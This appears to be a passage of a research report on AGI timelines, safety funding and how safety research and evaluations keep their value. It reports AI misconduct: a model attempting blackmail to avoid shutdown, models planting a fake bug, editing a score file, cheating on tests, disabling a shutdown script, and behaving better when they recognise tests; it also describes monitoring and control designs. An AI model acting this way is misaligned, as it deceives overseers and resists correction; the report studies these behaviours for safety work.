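| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think their values through and strike good bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, where 1 is close to the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

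The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. They summarise this as 30% to 50%. Both also value the 2035 scenario well above the 2045 scenario. The published note puts Taylor's difference at 93%, but it gives the product of her four probabilities for 2045 as 0.14, when they multiply to 0.16. Correcting this lowers the difference to about 75%.

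Taylor calculates the figures in the first row from her estimates of which country will lead and how risky its lead would be. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the United States leads and 50% if China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035, the risk under American leadership falls to 10%, because slower progress gives institutions time to prevent a coup, but China's chance of gaining the lead rises to 30%. The total is about 20%. By 2045, China's chance is 50% and the total is higher than in 2035.

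The low score for 2045 is therefore largely due to the 50% risk that Taylor assigns to Chinese leadership. If that risk were 20%, the first-row figures for 2035 and 2045 would be almost equal, at about 88%. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes mostly from the numbers in the third and fourth rows, which Taylor and MacAskill describe as guesses. They add that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Forethought published the work as a rough research note. Its figures are weak evidence that middle arrival matters more than early arrival, but they do show that a higher risk of takeover doesn't by itself make early arrival matter more.

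### Different advice for researchers and funders

By this estimate, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition, and advise them to concentrate on early arrival. They are less convinced that funders do. On short timelines, people are in short supply, and nobody could train enough new staff in a year or two to make good use of tens of billions of dollars. Over a decade, funders can increase their grants gradually and might eventually pay for AI workers as well. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for people who want to improve the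 future in ways other than preventing a takeover, since a takeover would make such work useless and they think one is less likely on long timelines.

They also see reasons why this advice might be wrong. Current models learn about human values from human writing, so a takeover may be less likely if AGI comes soon and is built with the same methods. Safety researchers also have influence at today's leading companies because they know many people there, and they would lose it if a government or a Chinese company took the lead.

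### Ord's broad timelines

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible arrival dates instead of choosing one. He worries that government ministers will use the uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual just because it probably won't erupt.

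Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He is less sure that people already working on AI safety should give it even more weight. They already hedge strongly, and some may be betting on early arrival, which would leave them with little to offer if it didn't happen. He thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

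Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It therefore has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that has its effect immediately. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63% chance that such AI arrives by January 2033, the end of the next presidential term. A project that takes until then would keep 37% of its value and would have to be 2.7 times as good. Both calculations assume that the project is useless once such AI exists. Long projects also take people away from direct safety work while few others are doing it, which Ord says can be the bigger drawback.

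Taking later dates seriously also changes what people should work on. By 2035, unemployment caused by AI may have made voters willing to accept rules that are politically impossible today, so Ord would consider a wider range of policies. He would also be slower to compromise his values to please the people who currently run companies and governments.

### Dividing a budget

How much a funder should hedge depends on how the benefit changes as spending on one scenario grows. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early and otherwise arrives later, and that the same spending does twice as much good if it arrives early.

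With constant returns, each dollar does as much good as the one before. A dollar of early-arrival work is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and a dollar of later-arrival work is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the funder should put the entire budget into later-arrival work.

With logarithmic returns, doubling the spending on a scenario always adds the same amount of good, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. If x is the share of the budget for early-arrival work, the funder should maximise

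0.6 × ln(x) + 0.7 × ln(1 − x)

The best split is where an extra dollar would do equal good on either side, so 0.6/x = 0.7/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6/1.3, or 46%.

The table adds two cases in between and shows how the answers change if early arrival has a 35% chance.

| Effect of doubling the money for one scenario | Early-arrival share at 30% | Early-arrival share at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount of good (logarithmic returns) | 46% | 52% |
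| Adds 41% to the good done (square-root returns) | 42% | 54% |
| Adds 87% (spending to the power 0.9) | 18% | 68% |
| Adds 100% (constant returns) | 0% | 100% |

In every row the funder maximises expected value, so the case for hedging comes from diminishing returns and does not require the funder to be risk-averse. Nobody can forecast AGI to within five percentage points. A change of that size in the forecast moves the whole budget from one side to the other when returns are constant, but hardly matters when they diminish quickly.

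Taylor and MacAskill's estimate would also reduce the share of funding for early arrival. Suppose the funder assumed double leverage in the early case because it could lower the risk of takeover by twice as much. If the future is worth 29% to 54% more when AGI comes later, the early advantage falls from 2 to between 1.3 and 1.55. With logarithmic returns and a 30% chance of early arrival, the best share for early arrival is then 36% to 40%.

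Returns on funding usually diminish because funders hire the best available people for the most promising ideas first. But some projects do almost nothing until they reach a certain size. If a company protects only half of the computers that store its models, thieves will steal them from the other half. A funder with too little money to finish two such projects should finish one.

### One person and a whole field

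The 46% figure applies to the field's total spending, so a small donor who agrees with it may still be right to fund only one side. Suppose the field spends $70 million on early-arrival work and $30 million on later-arrival work. With logarithmic returns and a 30% chance of early arrival, the next dollar is worth 0.6/70 on the early side and 0.7/30 on the later side, or about 2.7 times as much on the later side. A donor who would divide the full $100 million almost evenly should therefore give all of a $1 million donation to later-arrival work.

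To do this, donors have to know how the field divides its money now. Ord admits he doesn't know the full portfolio, and Delaney suggests someone should study it. Donors also need to know what other donors plan to do. If many of them rush to fill the same gap, they will create a gap on the other side.

Individuals have a further reason to specialise, because someone who splits a career between two kinds of work may never become very good at either. Delaney thinks people in AI companies or key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. An engineer at an AI company can change how the company tests its next model, whereas a sixteen-year-old can do little about that model but might be running a research group in 2040.

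In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. A doctoral programme fails the first test and an emergency project may fail the second, so the tests are more useful for judging the field as a whole, which can fund both.

### If the predicted year passes quietly

Concentrating on early arrival can also make people less willing to listen later. Ord warns that when forecasters name a year, most people treat it as a deadline, and if the year passes without incident, they may dismiss the forecasters and everyone associated with them. He expected some of this to happen in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a precise prediction although its authors meant it as an illustration.

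*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If companies do slow down and 2027 is uneventful, the forecasters can fairly point out that their forecast was conditional, but many people will not have noticed the condition.

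Christiano could lose credibility even if his estimate is right. If the risk of losing control within a year is 10%, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen that year, and critics will then probably call his warning a false alarm. Some already suspect the motives behind such warnings. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to stop at that explanation.

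A funder can include the harm from a false alarm when calculating a campaign's expected value. Suppose a public campaign about early arrival would do 10 units of good if AGI came early but 5 units of harm if it came later, because officials would ignore the next warning. With a 30% chance of early arrival, the expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the campaign is not worth running. It would be worth running if the harm were below about 4.3 units.

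Experts who expected a disaster and said nothing would also deserve to lose the public's trust. Recent mistakes have often come from underestimating the pace of progress. According to Zvi, Christiano told his interviewer that the most obvious error in his past predictions was to expect slower progress.

Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing the whole distribution and explaining what it implies. In the forecast Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by then. A forecaster in that position can say that the year will probably pass without such AI, and can name evidence that would change the forecast sooner, such as the gap Naam describes between benchmarks and real research tasks. Funders could also ask whether a group they support could still defend its public statements in 2032 if AGI had not arrived.

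## Does technical safety research keep its value across timelines?

Four tests help a funder judge which research would still be useful under each of several possible AGI arrival dates. Lead time is how long the work takes to produce something an AI company can use. Transfer is how far the results would still apply if companies built AGI differently from today's language models. Usefulness in a stall is how useful the work would be if AI progress nearly stopped. Capability spillover is how much the work also makes AI systems more capable or speeds their development.

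Research that can be finished quickly often loses much of its value if AGI arrives late. Suppose a tool for monitoring AI models takes one year to build and then loses 20% of its value each year as the models change, while a theoretical project takes ten years and then loses 2% a year. The table shows, for these invented figures, the share of each project's full value that remains when AGI arrives.

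| AGI arrives after | Monitoring tool | Theoretical project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 64% | 0% |
| 10 years | 13% | 100% |
| 25 years | 0.5% | 74% |

Neither project holds its value on every timeline. The tool's makers could preserve most of the tool's value by updating it every year, which costs money but doesn't require a forecast. The theoretical project's figures assume that it succeeds. If it had only a 10% chance of success, its expected value after ten years would be 10% of the full amount, slightly less than the tool's 13%.

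### DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind has mostly chosen work with short lead times. In the company's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were very unsure when powerful AI would arrive but found arrival by 2030 plausible. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, one the company could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. Other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they might not be ready in time.

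The plan has two lines of defence against an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The first is to train the system well, which requires people to judge work that they may not fully understand. In "amplified oversight", AI systems help them judge it. For example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge chooses between the answers. For the second, developers assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They limit what the model can reach, and a monitor that uses little computation checks everything it does and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more. Developers can add both defences to the way they already build and run models.

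Access limits and monitors need little lead time, because companies can install simple versions now. Amplified oversight is less certain to be ready in time, because Shah and colleagues describe their whole plan as a research agenda with many open problems.

The plan transfers well only if AI companies keep using today's general approach, in which systems learn from huge amounts of data and computing power. Shah and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption for about the next five years, because the approach still works and has no mature rival. They say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different approach replaced it. Access limits and activity logs would probably remain useful, since they come from ordinary computer security and work on almost any software.

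If AI progress stalled, much of the research would become irrelevant, but most of the danger would disappear too. Shah and colleagues call this failing "relatively gracefully". The company would have wasted some money and talent, but its defences against criminals who misuse current models would still be useful.

The plan leaves out three kinds of slower research that Shah and colleagues still think are worth funding: agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions), the basic science of how neural networks learn, and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification). A foundation with a long horizon could fund these without duplicating the company's work.

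DeepMind also postpones work on some dangers, including superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns during use. Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve without sudden large jumps, so researchers should see such dangers coming. One of their reasons for postponing work on goal drift was that AI systems were poor at learning new concepts on the spot, as shown by ARC-AGI, puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found hard. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals drift, but one reason for postponing the work had become much weaker in little more than a year. A company that postpones work on a danger therefore has to recheck its reasons often.

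### Interpretability and the race with capability

Interpretability is harder to judge because its greatest benefits may take many years to arrive. Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability could one day expose a model that passes every safety test by pretending to be well behaved, but in 2025 they thought it was too immature to do so.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for speeding up interpretability research. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would reliably find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other faults. He would "bet strongly" that researchers could build one within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. He saw a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably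 detecting most problems in models by 2027.

Amodei asked more researchers to join interpretability and supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought might give researchers another year or two. He called these measures good ideas in themselves with few serious downsides, which is close to a no-regret claim. However, he estimated that a full "brain scan" of a model was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035, which would be too late if AGI came before 2030. He argued that partial progress also helps, because each advance lets people diagnose more problems.

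VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports researcher Sayash Kapoor's warning against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. People judge most technologies by how reliably they perform. This is a good argument about software that scores loan applications, but it is weaker for a system that can recognise a test and behave better during it, because good test results are then poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

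Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, came to think that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work on specific safety problems, measuring its progress with tasks on current models.

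The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one model but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

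DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on this technique. At first they tried to make the features reproduce the model's activity more accurately, and they learned little about whether the technique was useful. Then they tried it on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that it was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better. These included probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to or subtract from that activity.

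The team's favourite example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The method needed only one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model.

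DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five. They say they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it is easy to spend years on research that leads nowhere. A commenter on their announcement replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a ten-year limit might have discouraged them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that researchers who try to raise their score on a practical task will end up neglecting understanding.

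Both objections matter more if AGI arrives late, because an unexpected discovery would then have decades to become useful. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

### What interpretability achieved in 2026

The biggest test of the field's progress in 2026 came in July, when Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. At each of its layers, a language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes to h would affect the state at the last layer, h_final, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

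J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies any internal state by J and converts the result into a ranked list of words that the model is, in general, ready to output.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words about testing from the model's internal states. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this change.

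| Result over 180 runs | Unchanged model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 runs | 13 runs (7%) |

A company that had looked only at the unchanged model's behaviour would have missed this tendency. In most runs the altered model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But six versions of one artificial scenario can't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. The intervention itself could also have caused some of the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team raised that possibility about the earlier Sonnet 4.5 experiment but doubted it had happened.

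The researchers also tried the lens on two models that other teams had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" as the model began its answer, and almost never did so for a normal model. It found nothing when the requests were unrelated to coding. The other model had a hidden aim of pleasing a biased scoring system. The lens picked up "reward" and "bias" even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and an older technique, the logit lens, found neither word. The results are encouraging, but the researchers knew each model's fault when they chose which words to count, so auditors looking for an unknown fault would have a harder job.

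A clean reading is also weak evidence that a model is safe. The lens detects only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the words it finds account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states. The researchers warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass this part of the model. Anthropic notes that the model can still produce fluent text and recall simple facts when researchers stop it from using the words the lens detects.

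Auditors already use related methods on models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's safety report on that model, has a section on suppressing the model's awareness of tests. The auditors repeated tests for deception, flattery and other misconduct with that awareness suppressed. The card, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, acknowledges that the model can often tell a test from real use without saying so, which is a good reason to repeat the tests this way. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to look for features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Nanda still thought the technique useful for this kind of open-ended search.

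The Jacobian lens also helped explain misconduct in transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit. In one case the model had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to plant a false one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it began adding the bug. In another, the model had to improve a program's performance score but edited the score file instead. The transcripts already contained the misconduct, so the lens mainly helped auditors judge whether the model had made a mistake or meant to deceive.

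Outsiders have less chance to check such findings because the most important tests require access to private models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, did reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model in its explainer *J-Space*. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic audit, argues that the company still underestimates test awareness. It adds that most of the evaluators were AI models from the same family, so they may agree because they share blind spots.

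### How interpretability fares on each timeline

If AGI arrives before 2030, simple tools will be much more useful than work toward a complete understanding of models. Probes, steering vectors and the Jacobian lens already work on leading models, and researchers can adapt them within months. Their value depends on whether companies give auditors enough time and act on what the auditors find. A new project to map every mechanism in a large model would probably finish too late.

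If AI arrives on the middle timeline, the ambitious programme would have a reasonable chance, provided Amodei's estimate of 2030 to 2035 is right. The main worry would then be whether current tools will work on later systems. The Jacobian lens translates internal states into words, so it may work badly on a system that reasons mostly in a form that doesn't correspond to words. DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in such systems extremely important, but thinks it is hard to study productively until someone knows what they will look like. Experienced researchers could adapt more easily than their tools, which is a reason to fund lasting teams as well as individual projects.

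If AGI arrives late, knowing which features Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained will be of little use. Basic findings are more likely to last. DeepMind's team gives the example of superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. That finding has stayed relevant for years and across different model designs.

Interpretability would also have some use if progress stalled. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models where the law requires them to explain their decisions, and that scientists want to know what models have learned about DNA and proteins. These benefits make interpretability a better hedge than research that matters only for superhuman AI, though they don't show that it is the best use of a safety researcher's time.

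### Three earlier bets

Earlier safety research offers some evidence on how well such work transfers. Three programmes began before large language models dominated the field.

The most successful was learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. A model learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the robot or game-playing program learned to act in ways the model scored highly. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and used it in 2022 to train its GPT-3 models to follow instructions. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, appeared that November.

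The method transferred because it needed only behaviour that people could compare and a system that could learn from their choices. It took about five years to reach a mass product. It also has limits that matter for newer systems. After safety training based on human feedback, one of the deliberately misbehaving models in the July 2026 study behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks as an agent.

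Early circuit analysis had a more mixed record. Between 2014 and 2020, as Amodei recounts, researchers studied networks that recognise images. They found individual neurons that responded to wheels or cars, and traced how a car detector checked for wheels below the car. From 2021 Anthropic's researchers tried the same approach on language models and quickly found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. But most neurons contained a jumble of concepts, so the researchers needed new tools, such as sparse autoencoders. The catalogue of car and wheel detectors was of little use, but the habit of looking for concepts and the connections between them transferred well, along with the people who had learned to do it.

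The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to do research that did not depend on any particular kind of AI. Its 2014 agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, covered questions such as how an ideal agent should reason about mathematical facts it has no time to compute, and how it could trust a more intelligent successor. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. The method was an impressive theoretical result but far too slow for practical use.

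Researchers have found little use for this mathematics in language models, which lack the explicit goals that much of the theory assumes. Some of the concepts have lasted better. In 2015 Soares and colleagues studied "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off, and researchers now test language models for it. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority, the model always complied. The team's question came from the earlier concept, but they answered it by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt.

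In January 2024, MIRI announced that it was shifting its focus mainly to policy and public communication because it doubted that technical research could succeed in time. Its technical agenda will have taken too long if AGI arrives in the next few years, but somebody may still find a use for the theory if AGI is another thirty years away.

These cases don't show that funders should always choose experiments over theory, because they are a poor sample. People remember human feedback because it worked, and few remember the projects that disappeared. A list written in advance is a fairer test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues in 2016, named five problems. Language-model researchers now work constantly on two of them: systems that exploit flaws in their reward, and the difficulty of supervising work that people can't easily check. A third, behaviour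 in situations unlike the training data, also remains central. Work on the other two, safe exploration and unwanted side effects, appears to have had less direct influence on language models, although many experiments at the time used small simulated worlds built to study them.

This list came from unusually influential people, several of whom went on to lead research on language models and took their methods with them. Someone with less influence over the next generation of AI should expect a lower success rate. The record also contains only one large change of approach, so we can't tell from it what would survive the next one.

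### Does safety research speed up AI?

Training on human feedback is also the clearest example of capability spillover. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. The method helped make chatbots popular, which attracted money and competitors to the field.

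Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay. He argued that people needed to try the simplest way of aligning a model before they could study harder ones. He also argued that holding the research back would have hidden how capable models already were, making progress more sudden once companies found out. The first argument is persuasive, since amplified oversight builds directly on human feedback. The second depends on how soon someone else would have commercialised the method. If competitors would have done so within months, the safety researchers who invented it did little to speed up AI.

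Better measurement still leaves some doubt about what counts as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of language models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on several benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, correlated strongly with general capability, but scores on others, such as tests of resistance to determined attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, did not.

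This correlation shows that a project can raise a safety score by making a model better at everything, and that ordinary progress would have raised the same score without the project. A funder of such a project would be paying for capability research labeled as safety research. The correlation doesn't show that safety research makes AI more capable, because more capable models may simply answer the safety questions better. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring whether safety improves by more than general capability would predict.

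Interpretability research has also produced some spillover. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, defends the field by listing its contributions to AI progress, which someone worried about spillover would count against it. One was the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Designers of state space models, a rival to the usual type of language model, used that discovery to improve their systems.

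In another example, researchers supervised by DeepMind's team studied what models learn from training in step-by-step reasoning. They found that an older base model could recover a substantial part of the improvement from this training if a reasoning model signaled when to go back and reconsider. The experiment showed where the improvement came from, which is useful both to people who monitor reasoning and to people who want more of it, but it did not produce a stronger model than the one they started with.

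These examples don't show how much faster AI progressed as a result. Companies were improving their models in many other ways, and most interpretability results have had no obvious effect on performance. But Amodei has said that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, particularly in industries that need explanations. A technique could speed up AI development by bringing in revenue, even if it never made a model more capable.

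Spillover probably varies a lot between projects. A steering vector that stops a model from noticing tests mainly helps testers, while a better way to judge difficult work helps anyone who trains AI, because they can use it to reward skill as well as honesty. The projects with the greatest potential for safety may therefore have some of the largest spillovers.

### When spillover removes the low-regret label

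A regret table normally assumes that the funder's choice doesn't affect when AGI arrives. Research with a large spillover breaks that assumption.

In the invented example of four ways to spend a budget, general research capacity scores 8 in middle arrival and 6 in early arrival, and its largest regret is 4. Suppose that early arrival also does 20 units of damage to society, and that building this capacity speeds up AI enough to make AGI arrive early instead of in the 2030s. Capacity then scores 6 − 20 = −14 instead of 8. Foundational research with no spillover would still have scored 6, so the largest regret from choosing capacity rises from 4 to 20, far above that of any other option.

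The speed-up matters even if it is uncertain. If the work has a probability x of bringing AGI forward in this way, its expected payoff in the middle scenario is 8 − 22x. Capacity stops being the best choice for that scenario once x exceeds about 9%, and its largest regret rises above 4 once x exceeds about 27%. A single grant would have a much smaller chance of moving the date, but it would also do much less good, so a small x is not enough to justify it. The funder has to compare the safety gained with the preparation time lost. In Gan's compute model, the largest regret also came from versions in which safety work advanced capability.

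Someone who expects AGI to go well could call the research low-regret even with a large spillover, because earlier AGI would bring new medicines and other advances sooner. A funder who pays for safety research because the world is unprepared can't easily use this argument, since spillover reduces the time left to prepare.

Secrecy can reduce the spillover, but it also has drawbacks. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later it concluded that the main programme had largely failed. Outsiders had few chances to correct the work while it was under way, and they could learn little from it afterwards. Before awarding a grant, a funder could instead ask applicants which results a capability team would want to use, and pay an independent reviewer to check their answers. The researchers could then publish most of their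 work and delay or restrict only the parts that would do more to speed up AI than to make it safer.

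## Do capability evaluations keep their value?

Spillover is less of a worry for capability evaluation than for research on training methods, because a test mostly shows what a model can already do. Evaluation is also the usual first example of a low-regret investment. Regardless of when AGI arrives, a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model can do, and so does a ministry deciding whether to move its research budget. In every scenario, Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in the ability to evaluate AI systems, because this expertise doesn't depend on one design. This is a good argument for employing evaluators, but the tests they write can become useless within months.

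### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if someone learns a fact before making it. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. A safeguard costs 10 units and prevents all the harm. Without it, a model with the capability does 100 units of harm. The test is free and never raises a false alarm, but it may miss the capability. (All these figures are invented.)

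| Policy | Cost if the capability is present | Cost if it is absent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy the safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never buy it | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Follow a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Follow a test that misses a quarter of dangerous cases | 32.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Follow a test that misses half | 55 | 0 | 11 |

Without a test, the company should always buy the safeguard, at a cost of 10. A perfect test lowers the expected cost to 2, so it is worth 8. A test that misses a quarter of dangerous cases is worth 3.5. If the test misses half, following it costs more than always buying the safeguard, so the company should ignore the result and the test is worth nothing.

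If the test misses a share m of dangerous cases, its value is

10 − [0.2 × (1 − m) × 10 + 0.2 × m × 100] = 8 − 18m

This reaches zero when m is about 44%. At that miss rate, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm equals the price of the safeguard.

The tolerable miss rate depends on how likely the danger was before the test.

| Chance that the capability is present | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that misses a quarter | Miss rate at which the test is worthless |
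|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.4 | 100% |
| 20% | 8 | 3.5 | 44% |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 11% |
| 80% | 2 | 0 | 3% |

When the danger is unlikely, the company would otherwise go without the safeguard, so even a poor test helps by catching some dangerous models. As models become more capable and the danger more likely, only a very accurate test can justify leaving the safeguard out. If the danger is 80% likely, the company would do better to buy the safeguard and spend its testing budget on checking that it works.

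A test is also worthless if nobody would act on the result. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A funder gets more from the same test by deciding in advance how to respond to each result, as in the plans with triggers.

### How quickly tests wear out

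METR's measurements of software tasks are probably the best-known evaluations of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly everything, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to guess how much longer.

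In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). The new collection was already "nearly saturated" according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, about four months after the expansion, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

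In June, cheating made the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considered none of these figures reliable, but it did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals.

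Other tests have lost their value too. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, came out in 2025, and by February 2026 Google's best model scored about 85%. Sarma and colleagues, who give these figures, still listed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below experts. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. The technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated.

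High scores don't always mean that a model has the ability the test is supposed to measure, because published questions can end up in training data. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but they are expensive. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continues, a collection that can measure up to 16 hours today would have to reach about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work, to remain useful for two years. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used in another study, one human attempt at one such task would cost about $150,000.

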